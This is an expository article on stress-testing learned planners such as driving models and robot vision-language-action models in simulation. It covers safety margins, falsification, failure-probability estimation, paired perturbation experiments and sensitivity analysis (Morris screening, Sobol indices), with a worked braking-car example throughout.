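# Stress-testing learned planners with simulated input perturbations to find safety violations

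## The planner, the perturbations and the safety constraint

Engineers stress-test a control system in simulation before anyone relies on it. They run the system many times in a computer model of its surroundings and deliberately change the conditions to find those under which it violates a safety constraint. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold throughout a run, such as hitting nothing or staying in the lane. The systems considered here are learned planners, which are trained models that map observations to actions or to a planned path. A learned planner may drive a car, move a robot or fly an aircraft. A language model that operates software one action at a time is also a learned planner.

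Most of the examples come from driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys planners whose inputs include camera images, lidar, radar, maps and route commands, and whose outputs range from steering and throttle to a whole trajectory. This line of work began before modern deep learning with ALVINN, a network that turned road images into steering commands. Many later planners learn by imitation, which means that training adjusts the model until its output resembles what a human driver did in the same situation. Any rule the planner follows, such as "brake at 30 metres", is a by-product of this training, and nobody writes it down.

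A planner trained by imitation may drift away from what the human driver did and reach situations that are rare in its training data, where its errors compound until the car leaves the route or collides. Guan and colleagues trace this known weakness through the field's history. To observe these compounding errors, a tester needs a closed-loop simulation, in which the planner's actions change what it observes next. An open-loop test compares the planner's output with a recorded drive, which continues unchanged however bad the output is.

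### Average scores and rare violations

Developers usually compare planners by their average score. For example, Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short simulated routes, multiplies the percentage of each route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction (0.60 for hitting a vehicle), then takes the mean over all routes as the driving score. A planner that hit a vehicle on one route in a hundred and otherwise drove perfectly would score 99.6 out of 100. If it hit a vehicle on only one route in ten thousand, a test of 220 routes would most probably contain no collision.

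The type of test also matters, because planners with near-perfect scores on short recorded clips can behave very differently over a whole route. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight planners on Bench2Drive and on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a single four-second trajectory against recorded traffic that does not react. All eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on NAVSIM's sub-score for avoiding at-fault collisions, but the share of closed-loop routes they completed without an infraction ranged from 16% to 70%. Eight planners make a small sample, and infractions include offences other than collisions, such as running a red light. Wang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that small deviations compound in closed loop.

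Ordinary driving is a slow way to find rare events. *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that each additional hour of fleet driving consists mostly of common scenarios, so rare events become more and more expensive to collect. Random simulation has the same problem once the planner is good. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial truck planner, built on rules and optimisation rather than learning, in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck. Two thousand runs with random sensor noise produced no collisions, but two directed searches in the same scenario did find some.

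### Why the rule cannot simply be read

An engineer who doesn't trust average results might prefer to inspect the planner itself. They could find the braking threshold in a line of a hand-written program, but a neural network's rule from input to output is the joint effect of millions or billions of weights, none of which means anything alone. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reports that analysts can prove properties of small networks directly from the weights, but that large networks are generally beyond these techniques. It defines a black box as a system whose model is either unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A tester who has every weight of a large planner may therefore still have to treat it as a black box.

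Many recent planners keep structured intermediate outputs that engineers can inspect, such as a list of detected objects or a map of occupied space, so Guan and colleagues are right to object to the cruder version of the black-box complaint. These outputs help explain mistakes afterwards, but engineers cannot use them to determine what the planner will do with an input nobody has tried.

The tester can only try inputs and observe the results. This works for almost any system, but Corso and colleagues point out that complete coverage of a black box may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples. A single failing run disproves the claim that the planner never breaks the constraint, while passing runs only increase confidence in it.

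### A test run as a function

In the survey's formulation, the planner and the simulator are fixed and only the perturbation varies. A perturbation, written x, is a deliberate change to what the planner receives or faces. It is often a sequence with one value for each time step. The simulator turns x into a trajectory of states, s = f(x). Any randomness in the simulator must also be included in x, because otherwise the same x could produce different trajectories.

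A further step turns the trajectory into one number, the margin m(x), which is negative exactly when the run broke the safety constraint. The failure region is the set of all x with m(x) < 0. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) gives the example of a robot among obstacles, where the margin can be the signed distance to the nearest obstacle.

More complicated constraints need a recipe. Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out the usual arithmetic:

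- A condition such as "gap greater than c" contributes the gap minus c.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" and "always" take the minimum.
- "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum.

Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. At each instant the margin is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100), and the run's margin is the smallest of these values. Aircraft that pass at the same height but 800 feet apart have a margin of 300. If they come within 400 feet horizontally and 60 feet vertically, the margin is −40.

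Researchers in temporal logic call this number robustness. Unlike a plain pass or fail, it separates a near miss from a comfortable pass, so a search can use it to move toward a violation. Only its sign has a fixed meaning, because its size depends on the units. A quantity with large values can also dominate the others, so Zeng and colleagues divide each condition's value by a typical scale, which leaves the sign unchanged.

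The choice of constraint decides what counts as a failure. A safety constraint only rules out bad events, so a car that never moves satisfies it. Some collisions also reveal little about the planner because it could not have avoided them. One search by Warner and colleagues produced nine collisions. Avoiding four of them would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of, and they attributed the other five to the planner. Zeng and colleagues address this in their test scenarios by generating a response that the tested car could have used to escape.

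### The braking car

For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and braking at 8 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. If its planner has learned to brake when the perceived gap is 30 m, the car has 5 m to spare.

Now let two things go wrong. The range sensor over-estimates the gap by e metres, so that when the planner perceives 30 m the true gap is only 30 − e. The brakes also respond t seconds later than usual, and in that time the car covers another 20t metres. The margin is the distance left when the car has stopped:

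m = (30 − e − 20t) − 25 = 5 − e − 20t metres.

Suppose that e and t are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 m and 0.05 s. Negative values are harmless here, because a negative e means the sensor under-estimates the gap and a negative t means the brakes respond sooner than usual. Someone testing a real planner would not have the formula, only the one value of m that the simulator returned for each pair (e, t) she tried.

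In a plot with e on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical axis, the boundary m = 0 is a straight line from e = 5 m to t = 0.25 s. The failure region lies above and to the right of this line, where every point is a collision. The origin, where both perturbations are zero, lies below it. If each axis is scaled in standard deviations, ordinary runs form a round cloud around the origin, and the line crosses both axes at 5. The closest point on the line to the origin is (2.5, 2.5), about 3.5 standard deviations away. The sum e + 20t has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 m, and exceeds 5 m with a probability of about 2 in 10,000.

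Nearly all of that risk comes from the two errors occurring together. The sensor error alone would have to reach five standard deviations to cause a violation, which happens about three times in ten million. When both errors occur together, 2.5 standard deviations of each are enough, and each error exceeds that level about six times in a thousand. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) describes the same effect in real traffic, where low friction, delayed braking and poor visibility can be dangerous together even if none of them is extreme. The total number of simulated kilometres does not show that the test ever reached such a combination.

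The example also shows that the mean margin is not enough to judge safety. If the margin had a standard deviation of 2.5 m instead of 1.41 m, its mean would still be 5 m, but the car would hit the obstacle in about 2.3% of runs, more than a hundred times as often.

Real failure regions are rarely this simple. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists two difficulties: failures are rare, and they may be of several kinds, so the region can consist of separate pieces. With a new sensor error at every time step, x also has far more than two dimensions, so no one can draw the region.

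### What to perturb, and how likely it is

Stanford AI Lab's plain-language overview of the field lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather as typical disturbances. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (2026) defines a robot's test scenario as a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, which may include actuator faults and errors in the model of the robot. Zeng and colleagues alter an existing traffic scene just enough to turn a neighbouring car into a threat, for example by having it cut in at a short gap. Learned planners failed more often on the altered scenes than on the originals.

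For a language model that operates software, the perturbations differ but enter the set-up in the same way. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists server instability, half-loaded pages, unexpected pop-ups and changed database layouts, and describes how small disturbances compound over a long task, much as steering errors do on a long route. The prompt can vary too. *SCARCE* (2026) considers a hypothetical population of users, a given fraction of them hostile, and the probability of a safety policy violation in each turn of conversation.

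Answering that question requires a disturbance model, a probability distribution p(x) that gives how likely each perturbation is in use. According to Corso and colleagues, testers build it from expert knowledge or learn it from data. Warner and colleagues instead started from a requirement on position accuracy, because measuring a real sensor's noise is expensive and the result holds for only one hardware configuration. They gave the error along the road a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulation. This argument assumes that smaller errors never make the planner behave worse, which is true for the braking car but needs checking for a learned planner.

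The failure probability depends heavily on the choice of p(x). At 30 m the truck formula gives a standard deviation of 1.6 m. Using that instead of 1 m in the braking example raises the failure probability from about 2 to about 40 in 10,000, even though the planner and the failure region are unchanged. For hostile prompts there is no sensor requirement to start from, and the failure probability depends directly on the assumed share of hostile users.

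### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, and the braking car gives each a different answer.

Falsification is the search for any x with m(x) < 0. An over-estimate of 6 m with no extra delay qualifies because it gives a margin of −1 m. This proves that the planner can fail in the simulator, but the car would practically never meet a six-standard-deviation error like this. Falsification in its basic form does not account for how likely x is.

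The most likely failure is the failing x with the highest density p(x). For independent normal errors, the density falls with distance from the origin, measured in standard deviations. The most likely failure is therefore at or just beyond the nearest point of the boundary, where the over-estimate is 2.5 m and the delay is 0.125 s. The density there is about 500 times as high as at the point where the sensor error alone uses up the 5 m. An engineer deciding what to repair learns more from this failure than from an arbitrary one.

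The failure probability is the chance that an x drawn from p(x) falls in the failure region, which is about 2 in 10,000 for the braking car. Corso and colleagues connect estimating this probability with acceptance and certification. The direct method is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many inputs at random and counts the share that fail. The car would fail about once in 4,900 runs, so a tester who stopped after 2,000 would see no collision about two times in three. Failures this rare motivate importance sampling, which draws failing inputs more often and corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

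A single formula links falsification, the most likely failure and the failure probability. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) obtains the distribution of failures by taking the disturbance model, setting it to zero wherever the system does not fail, and dividing by a constant µ so that the total probability is again one. Falsification searches for any one point where this distribution is positive, the distribution's peak is the most likely failure, and µ is the failure probability. Some methods attempt all three tasks at once, including the one in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023). The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026) also covers falsification and failure probability, according to Penguin Random House's description, before it turns to formal methods,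 which aim to prove that no input in a stated set leads to failure.

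## Controlled experiments: perturbing one input at a time, and several together

A controlled experiment is the simplest way to find out what a perturbation does to a learned planner. The tester fixes a set of starting situations, each with a random seed, the number that determines the simulator's random draws. She runs the planner once from each situation with no perturbation. Then she repeats every run with one perturbation at increasing strengths, and compares each perturbed run with the clean run from the same situation and seed. Since nothing else differs, she can attribute a change in outcome to the perturbation.

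### Why the runs come in pairs

Starting the clean and perturbed runs in matched pairs, both from the same situation, removes most of the chance differences in difficulty between them. A cup at the edge of a table is awkward to grasp whether or not the camera image is noisy. If the clean and perturbed runs started from different situations, part of the difference in their results would come from how hard those situations happened to be.

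Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the algebra for any two versions of a simulated system. With outcomes Y₀ (clean) and Y₁ (perturbed) and n pairs, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(Y₀) + Var(Y₁) − 2 Cov(Y₀, Y₁)] / n.

If the two outcomes have equal variance and correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the standard error of their estimated difference by √(1 − ρ) relative to independent runs, which lack the covariance term. A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the width of the interval, which would otherwise take four times as many runs. Pairing has no benefit when the correlation is zero and is worse than independent runs when it is negative.

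Sharma's example compares a simulated economy with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The paired analysis estimated the change in wealth inequality, on the Gini scale, at between −0.052 and −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave a range of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, the tester counts the pairs whose outcome changed. Suppose a robot succeeds in 120 of 200 clean runs and 100 of 200 perturbed ones, with b = 25 pairs going from success to failure and c = 5 going the other way. With n = 200 pairs, the loss is (b − c)/n, or 10 percentage points. Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, about 2.6 points, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 4.8 to 15.2 points. Without the pairing, the same totals would give an interval from 0.3 to 19.7 points.

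This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but pairs from the same task tend to fail together, which makes the interval too narrow. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, therefore resample whole tasks. They draw 40 tasks at random from their 40, with repeats allowed, keep all ten configurations of each task drawn, and recompute the result. They do this 4,000 times and use the spread of the results to get the interval.

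### One perturbation at a time

Two studies from 2026 apply the paired design to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Both use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose 40 tabletop tasks include putting a bowl on a plate and opening a drawer.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 perturbations, one at a time. Ten of these alter the camera image, four the instruction, three the robot's sense of its own position, three the execution of its commands, and two the scene. Each has three severities. For example, a mask hides 10%, 20% or 40% of the image, and commands arrive one, three or five steps late. With five seeds per task, each model made 13,200 perturbed runs and 200 clean ones.

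The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of clean runs but only 40% to 63% of perturbed runs. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of clean runs, but under perturbation GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57.38% and AVA-VLA in 49.67%.

When Chen and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to the instruction, AVA-VLA's success rate fell to between 1% and 1.5%, while GR00T-N1.7's stayed above 61%. Each of the 22 perturbations has equal weight in the total, so this one accounts for about 2.8 of the 7.71 points in that gap. An operator whose robot receives only fixed, short commands could reasonably ignore this perturbation. Chen and colleagues likewise note that a robot with frequent communication delays needs a different weighting from one that works in poor light.

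The success rates at each severity (in %) also follow very different patterns:

| Model and perturbation | Clean | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, motion blur | 97 | 65 | 34.5 | 0.5 |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | 95.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| AVA-VLA, irrelevant clauses | 95 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| π0.5, brightness | 97 | 74 | 75 | 74.5 |
| π0.5, stray objects on the table | 97 | 75.5 | 82 | 93 |

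The last two rows are odd because π0.5 lost 23 points under a small change in brightness and no more under a large one, and it did better with five stray objects than with one. It lost at least 21 points under the mildest setting of each of the 22 perturbations, including image compression so light that a person would hardly notice it. Chen and colleagues suggest that chance, task-specific effects and lucky side effects could explain small reversals, but none of these explains why the initial drop is so uniform.

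The drop looks even stranger next to Sawada and Kasahara's results. Both studies tested UniVLA. In Sawada and Kasahara's experiment, its success rate was 93.9% without perturbation and 88.8% under the strongest lighting changes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it fell from 79% to 56% under the mildest brightness change. The comparison is imperfect because the studies define lighting differently and connect the model to the simulator in different ways. Still, part of the loss in LIBERO-MOR may come from an unintended difference between the clean and perturbed runs. Running the perturbation code with its strength set to zero would reveal such a difference. The ranking of the seven models is less vulnerable to this problem because they all went through the same procedure.

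Even a flawless experiment of this kind establishes cause only at the levels tested. The stray-object row suggests that a stronger perturbation does not always do more harm, and a planner that passes at two severities may still fail somewhere between them. Testers also can't easily rank perturbations by the damage they do at "strong", because there is no common scale for comparing the strength of a 40% mask with that of a five-step delay.

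### Several perturbations at once

The braking car from the previous section shows what a one-at-a-time experiment can miss. Its margin is m = 5 − e − 20t metres, where e is the sensor's over-estimate of the gap and t the extra delay of the brakes. Suppose that the tester raises each error in steps of one standard deviation, up to three:

- With e = 3 m and no delay, the margin is 2 m.
- With t = 0.15 s and a perfect sensor, the margin is also 2 m.
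- With both errors together, the margin is −1 m, and the car overshoots by 1 m.

The car stays safe when either error alone is as large as three standard deviations, but some combinations of the two errors within that range are unsafe. A tester who varied only one error at a time would see every run pass and might declare the car safe across the whole range.

Recording the margin instead of a pass would have helped, because each error uses up 3 m and together they use up 6 m, more than the 5 m available. But the losses add exactly only because the formula is a sum. Driving at 21 m/s instead of 20 lengthens the car's stopping distance by 2.56 m, and braking at 7.5 m/s² instead of 8 lengthens it by 1.67 m. Together they lengthen it by 4.40 m, which is more than the sum of the two, 4.23 m. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.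 It is small here, but in a learned planner nobody knows its size beforehand.

Sawada and Kasahara designed their benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, to measure how perturbations combine. They tested six models on 400 fixed configurations, each pairing a task with a starting state. The six perturbations alter the camera position, the lighting, the arm's starting pose, the image quality, the execution of commands and the wording of the instruction. At each of three severities, they ran every configuration with each perturbation alone and then with all six together at the same values. At the highest severity, the camera swung by up to 28° and commands lagged by up to 130 milliseconds.

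What the single runs predict for the combination depends on which configurations fail. Suppose that two perturbations each leave 75% success. If failures were independent, 56% of configurations would survive both. If the two perturbations defeat the same quarter of the configurations, 75% survive both, and if they defeat different quarters, only 50% do. Sawada and Kasahara therefore compare three numbers:

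- S_indep is the product of the six single-perturbation success rates.
- S_conj is the share of configurations that succeeded under each of the six perturbations separately.
- S_sim is the share that succeeded with all six at once.

For five of the six models, S_conj was higher than S_indep at every severity. The gap for OpenVLA-OFT at the mildest severity was 4.6 points. Different perturbations tended to cause failures in the same configurations, so multiplying the success rates underestimated combined success. The sixth model, PredVLA, failed so often on reworded instructions that its combined success was close to zero, which left little to measure.

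Losses from combined perturbations exceeded what the paired single-perturbation runs predicted for some models but not others. In ten of the 18 pairings of model and severity, the interval for S_sim − S_conj excluded zero. At medium severity, VLA-JEPA did 11 points worse than predicted (interval 2.75 to 19.5), while SmolVLA did 5.5 points better (1.75 to 9.5). A complete repeat with a new seed confirmed VLA-JEPA's shortfall, but SmolVLA's advantage was no longer distinguishable from zero, and π0.5's shortfall at medium severity shrank from 7 points to 3.

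These averages also hide differences between single and combined test results for individual configurations. OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity matched its prediction to within a quarter of a point, yet 54 of its 400 configurations passed all six single tests and failed the combined one, while 55 failed at least one single test and passed the combined one. For a safety argument, the 54 matter more than the average because the single tests alone would have missed those failures. VLA-JEPA at the mildest severity failed the combined test on 52 configurations, 39 of which had passed all the single tests.

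Three of the models, including VLA-JEPA, choose their actions partly at random, so some of their configurations would change outcome if rerun with the same inputs. In the repeat, the share of newly failing configurations changed by at most 2.25 percentage points. This makes the rate credible but doesn't prove that the combined perturbations caused each failure. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the three, so random action choice cannot explain its 109 changes.

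Testing all six perturbations together cannot identify which two or three of them caused the damage. Six perturbations have 57 combinations of two or more. The 22 perturbations in LIBERO-MOR form 231 pairs, which makes 2,079 settings when each perturbation has three severities. At 200 runs per setting, testing one model on the pairs alone would take 415,800 runs, compared with the 13,200 that Chen and colleagues used per model. Sensitivity indices, which divide the variation in an outcome among inputs and their combinations, are estimated from designs that vary many inputs at once.

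### Task failures and safety violations

LIBERO-CTRL and LIBERO-MOR both score whether the robot completed its task, not whether it broke a safety constraint. An arm may count as successful even if it sweeps a glass off the table on its way to the plate, and it fails if it stops halfway without hurting anyone.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models break safety constraints on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, without perturbations. Its constraints, written in signal temporal logic, included limits of 200 newtons on contact force and 5 mm on the movement of objects the robot had no reason to touch. Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90% of runs, but each still broke a constraint in 18% to 28% of runs. GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA-7B, but a smaller share of its runs were safe (72.0% against 77.4%).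 These figures depend heavily on the thresholds, since moving a bystander object 6 mm breaks a constraint but would hardly count as an accident. Similarly, *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, 2026) found that six robots navigating by natural-language instructions touched obstacles in 38.5% to 56.8% of their successful runs, in a simulator that let them slide along whatever they hit.

Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, count successes and violations separately. OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the four models with full results, had these outcomes:

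- 42% of runs succeeded safely.
- 6% succeeded with a violation.
- 37% failed safely.
- 15% failed with a violation.

Its task-failure rate was 52% and its violation rate was 21%. Measuring risk by task failure would have more than doubled the apparent risk and still missed the unsafe runs that completed the task.

Lyu and colleagues also made the camera image progressively worse and tracked a safety cost, which grows as a margin such as the distance to a hot surface falls below a warning level. This cost rose before the success rate collapsed, so someone recording only success would have noticed the problem late. However, they added each visual change on top of the earlier ones, so it is hard to attribute the later rise to any single change.

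*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the experiment a safety tester would want, because it applies one perturbation at a time and counts collisions. For π0.5, rearranging the objects on the table raised the collision rate from 2.7% to 6.3%, while the success rate barely changed, from 58.0% to 56.3%. Shifting the camera's viewpoint raised the collision rate to 4.7% and the success rate to 60.7%, so anyone looking only at success would have concluded that the new viewpoint did no harm. These low rates rest on few collisions, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the changes, so the result is suggestive at best. Many of the failed runs involved no violation, because the arm hesitated until time ran out or carefully picked up the wrong object.

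The collision rate without perturbations also depends on the test setup. Cui and colleagues had trained π0.5 on collision-free demonstrations. In *VLSA* (2025), which places obstacles in LIBERO scenes, the base version of the same model avoided collisions in fewer than one run in five.

Driving studies can also count collisions, but reporting them relative to a baseline can mislead. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports collisions under corrupted sensor data as a percentage of each model's own baseline. OpenEMMA scored below 100%, so it appeared to do better than with clean data, because it already collided so often that corruption could add few more collisions. *Lost in Fog* (2026) applies eight sensor corruptions to a driving model in 1,996 scenarios. Because it tests in open loop, where a collision rate cannot be calculated, it counts planned paths that deviate by more than 5 m.

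Such stand-ins can miss the perturbations that matter most. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) applied camera and lidar perturbations to recorded data and then to the live sensors of a full-size car. Some perturbations that had looked mild on the recordings made the moving car leave its lane or collide.

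## Sensitivity analysis: which inputs drive violations

Sensitivity analysis is a family of methods for measuring how much each input of a model contributes to changes in its output. In a stress test, the inputs are the perturbations and the output is usually the margin. The results can help engineers decide which sensor to improve and help testers choose the perturbations for a longer search.

### Gradients at a single point

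The cheapest measure is the gradient. The tester picks a starting point x, usually the run with no perturbation, raises one input by a small amount h, and computes

[m(x with input i raised by h) − m(x)] / h.

Estimating the margin's gradient by forward finite differences takes d + 1 runs for d inputs. The braking car's margin, m = 5 − e − 20t, has a gradient of −1 for the sensor error e and −20 for the brake delay t. These gradients compare a 1 m error with a 1 s delay, but 1 s is 20 standard deviations of the delay. Multiplying the size of each gradient by the standard deviation of its input (1 m for e and 0.05 s for t) gives 1 m for both, so typical variation in either input affects the margin equally.

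This kind of scaling assumes a roughly linear model, as Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW assessed its first system that lets the driver look away from the road. Most of their hazard scenarios are not linear. Even in the braking example, stopping distance is not linear in speed. At 20 m/s, each extra metre per second adds 2.5 m to the stopping distance, so the gradient predicts an extra 12.5 m at 25 m/s, but the actual increase is 14.1 m.

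Backpropagation computes the gradient of a neural network planner's output with respect to all its inputs in one backward pass. To get the gradient of the margin, the tester also needs a differentiable simulator. A gradient taken at the starting point may miss an input that has no effect there but a large one elsewhere. If the test records only whether the car collided, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change hardly ever turns a safe stop into a collision.

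### Morris screening

A method that Morris proposed in 1991 repeats the one-at-a-time idea from many starting points:

1. Divide the range of each input into a few levels, typically four.
2. Pick a random point on this grid and run the simulation.
3. Change one input by a fixed step Δ and run again. From there change the next input, and continue until every input has changed once.
4. Repeat the whole path from r random starting points.

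Each change gives an elementary effect, which is the change in output divided by Δ. The tester computes two numbers for each input. The mean of the absolute effects, μ*, measures how influential the input is. Absolute values prevent positive and negative effects from cancelling. The standard deviation of the effects, σ, shows whether the effect depends on where in the input space the step was taken. A large σ means that the input acts nonlinearly or interacts with others, but the tester cannot tell which from σ alone.

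A path has d + 1 runs, so r paths take r(d + 1) runs. *The Uranie platform* (2018) gives 5 to 10 as the usual number of paths. In *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, Iooss and Lemaître (2014) screened a small model of a river and a dyke with eight inputs and five paths, which took 45 runs. They found that three inputs had no visible effect on either output and fixed them at typical values for the rest of the study. Ten paths over the 22 perturbations of the LIBERO-MOR benchmark would take 230 runs from a given starting situation.

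Not every system allows such a reduction. *Bayesian Calibration for Activity Based Models* (2022) applied the method to five inputs of a transport simulator and could drop none of them, because all five mattered and most had a high σ.

A sensitivity analysis needs a rule for handling runs that fail for technical reasons. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a study of a physiology simulator with seven inputs and 160 runs per condition, discards an elementary effect if either of its two runs was flagged. Before applying this rule to a planner, a tester should check that the flagged runs are not the ones that ended in a collision.

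When there are many inputs, the tester can move all the inputs in a group at once. If a simulation adds a separate error to three sensor readings at each of 100 time steps, it has 300 inputs, and ten paths require 3,010 runs. Grouping the errors by sensor reduces this to 40 runs. However, errors within a group may push the margin in opposite directions and cancel, so a group can look harmless when its members are not. Iooss and Lemaître also mention sequential bifurcation, in which the tester splits an influential group in half, tests each half, and continues until she reaches single inputs.

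### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs. For an output Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The term E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ has a given value and all other inputs vary. The index is the share of the variance that this average accounts for. The total index is

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y),

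which is the share that remains, on average, when every input except Xᵢ has a known value. With independent inputs the total index is at least as large as the first-order index, and the difference between them comes from interactions. For the braking car each error contributes a variance of 1 m² to the margin, out of 2 m². Both first-order indices are therefore 0.5, and so are both total indices, since the formula is a plain sum.

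Nobody has such a formula for a real planner, so the tester estimates the indices from runs. The usual design is the Saltelli scheme:

1. Draw two tables, A and B, each with N random inputs from the disturbance model, and run every row.
2. For each input i, make a copy of A with column i taken from B, and run those N rows too.
3. Compare the outputs row by row. A row of B and the matching row of the copy share only Xᵢ, so the covariance of their outputs, divided by Var(Y), estimates Sᵢ. A row of A and the matching row of the copy differ only in Xᵢ, so half their mean squared difference, divided by Var(Y), estimates S_Tᵢ.

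This takes N(d + 2) runs. With N = 1,000 and d = 22 perturbations, that is 24,000 runs, far fewer than the 415,800 needed to test all pairs in the previous section. However, the indices do not identify particular pairs, and a thousand rows may be too few. Iooss and Lemaître report that in common practice it can take about 10,000 runs to estimate the index of one input with an uncertainty of 10%, and that evenly spread, quasi-random inputs sometimes reduce this tenfold. If the planner or the simulator behaves partly at random, the random seed counts as one more input, and its total index shows how much of the variation comes from that randomness.

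Many engineers run fewer simulations by fitting a fast approximation, or surrogate, and computing the indices from that. *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026) used a random forest that explained 93% of the variance in held-out simulations. The wheel's outer radius ranked as the most important input, but the indices could not show whether a larger wheel was better. Separate plots put the best radius between about 9 and 12 cm. In a safety test, a surrogate can also be accurate on average but wrong in the small region where the failures are.

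### Margin or failure as the output

The even split between the braking car's two errors depends on using the margin as the output. Suppose the tester instead records 1 for a collision and 0 for a safe stop. The variance of this outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the failure probability, about 2.03 × 10⁻⁴.

For a given sensor error e, the car collides if the delay, measured in standard deviations, exceeds 5 − e. The probability of that is Φ(e − 5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first-order index of the sensor error is therefore

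(E[Φ(e − 5)²] − p²) / (p(1 − p)) ≈ (6.14 × 10⁻⁶ − 0.04 × 10⁻⁶) / (2.03 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.03.

The delay has the same first-order index by symmetry. With only two inputs, the total index of one is 1 minus the first-order index of the other, so both total indices are 0.97. About 94% of the variance in the outcome comes from the interaction between the two inputs. Knowing the exact sensor error is seldom enough to determine whether the car will collide, because that also depends on the delay.

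Removing either error would cut the failure probability from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10 million. An engineer who looked only at the first-order indices for failure might miss this and conclude that neither error was worth fixing.

The margin can also understate an input's importance. Suppose the road is icy in one run in 10,000 and ice lengthens the stopping distance by 10 m. Ice then contributes only 0.01 m² to a variance of 2.01 m², so its total index for the margin is 0.005, and most testers would ignore it. But nearly every icy run ends in a collision, which raises the failure probability from 2 to 3 in 10,000, so a third of all collisions happen on ice. If the output is instead whether the run ends in a collision, the index of ice is about 0.33.

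Published studies also show that the effects of inputs depend on which output is analyzed. In Iooss and Lemaître's dyke model, the inputs affected overflow height almost linearly and without interaction, but the same 45 runs showed strong nonlinear or joint effects on cost. For a simulated vehicle radio network, *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026) reports first-order indices that summed to about 0.90 for the probability of a packet collision, so interactions were weak. For mean packet delay, however, one-at-a-time analysis and Sobol indices ranked the inputs differently.

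When failures are rare, estimating sensitivity indices for a yes/no outcome takes many runs. A Saltelli design for the braking car with N = 10,000 takes 40,000 runs, of which about eight would be collisions, too few to estimate any index.

### Indices aimed at failure

Fort, Klein and Rachdi (2018), in *New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast*, choose a loss function whose average is smallest at the quantity the study is meant to estimate. For the mean, squared error is one such function. The index of an input is the proportion by which the smallest achievable average loss falls once the value of that input is known. With squared error, this is the first-order Sobol index. For the probability of exceeding a threshold, it is the Sobol index of the yes/no outcome, so the 0.03 above is also a goal-oriented index.

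The result is different again for quantiles, such as the stopping distance that only 1% of runs exceed. In one of their examples, the output is the sum of a positive random input and a negative one with the same spread. Each input has a Sobol index of 0.5, but at the 99% quantile their formula gives about 0.80 for the positive input and 0.06 for the negative one. An input that only lowers a risk can therefore account for half the variance but barely affect the worst cases.

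Fort and colleagues also use a standard test function with three inputs:

y = sin(x₁) + 7 sin²(x₂) + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin(x₁).

The third input has a first-order index of exactly zero because it only multiplies sin(x₁), which averages to zero, but it matters more than the second input at extreme quantiles. Its total index is about 0.24, so a tester who checked total indices would have kept it.

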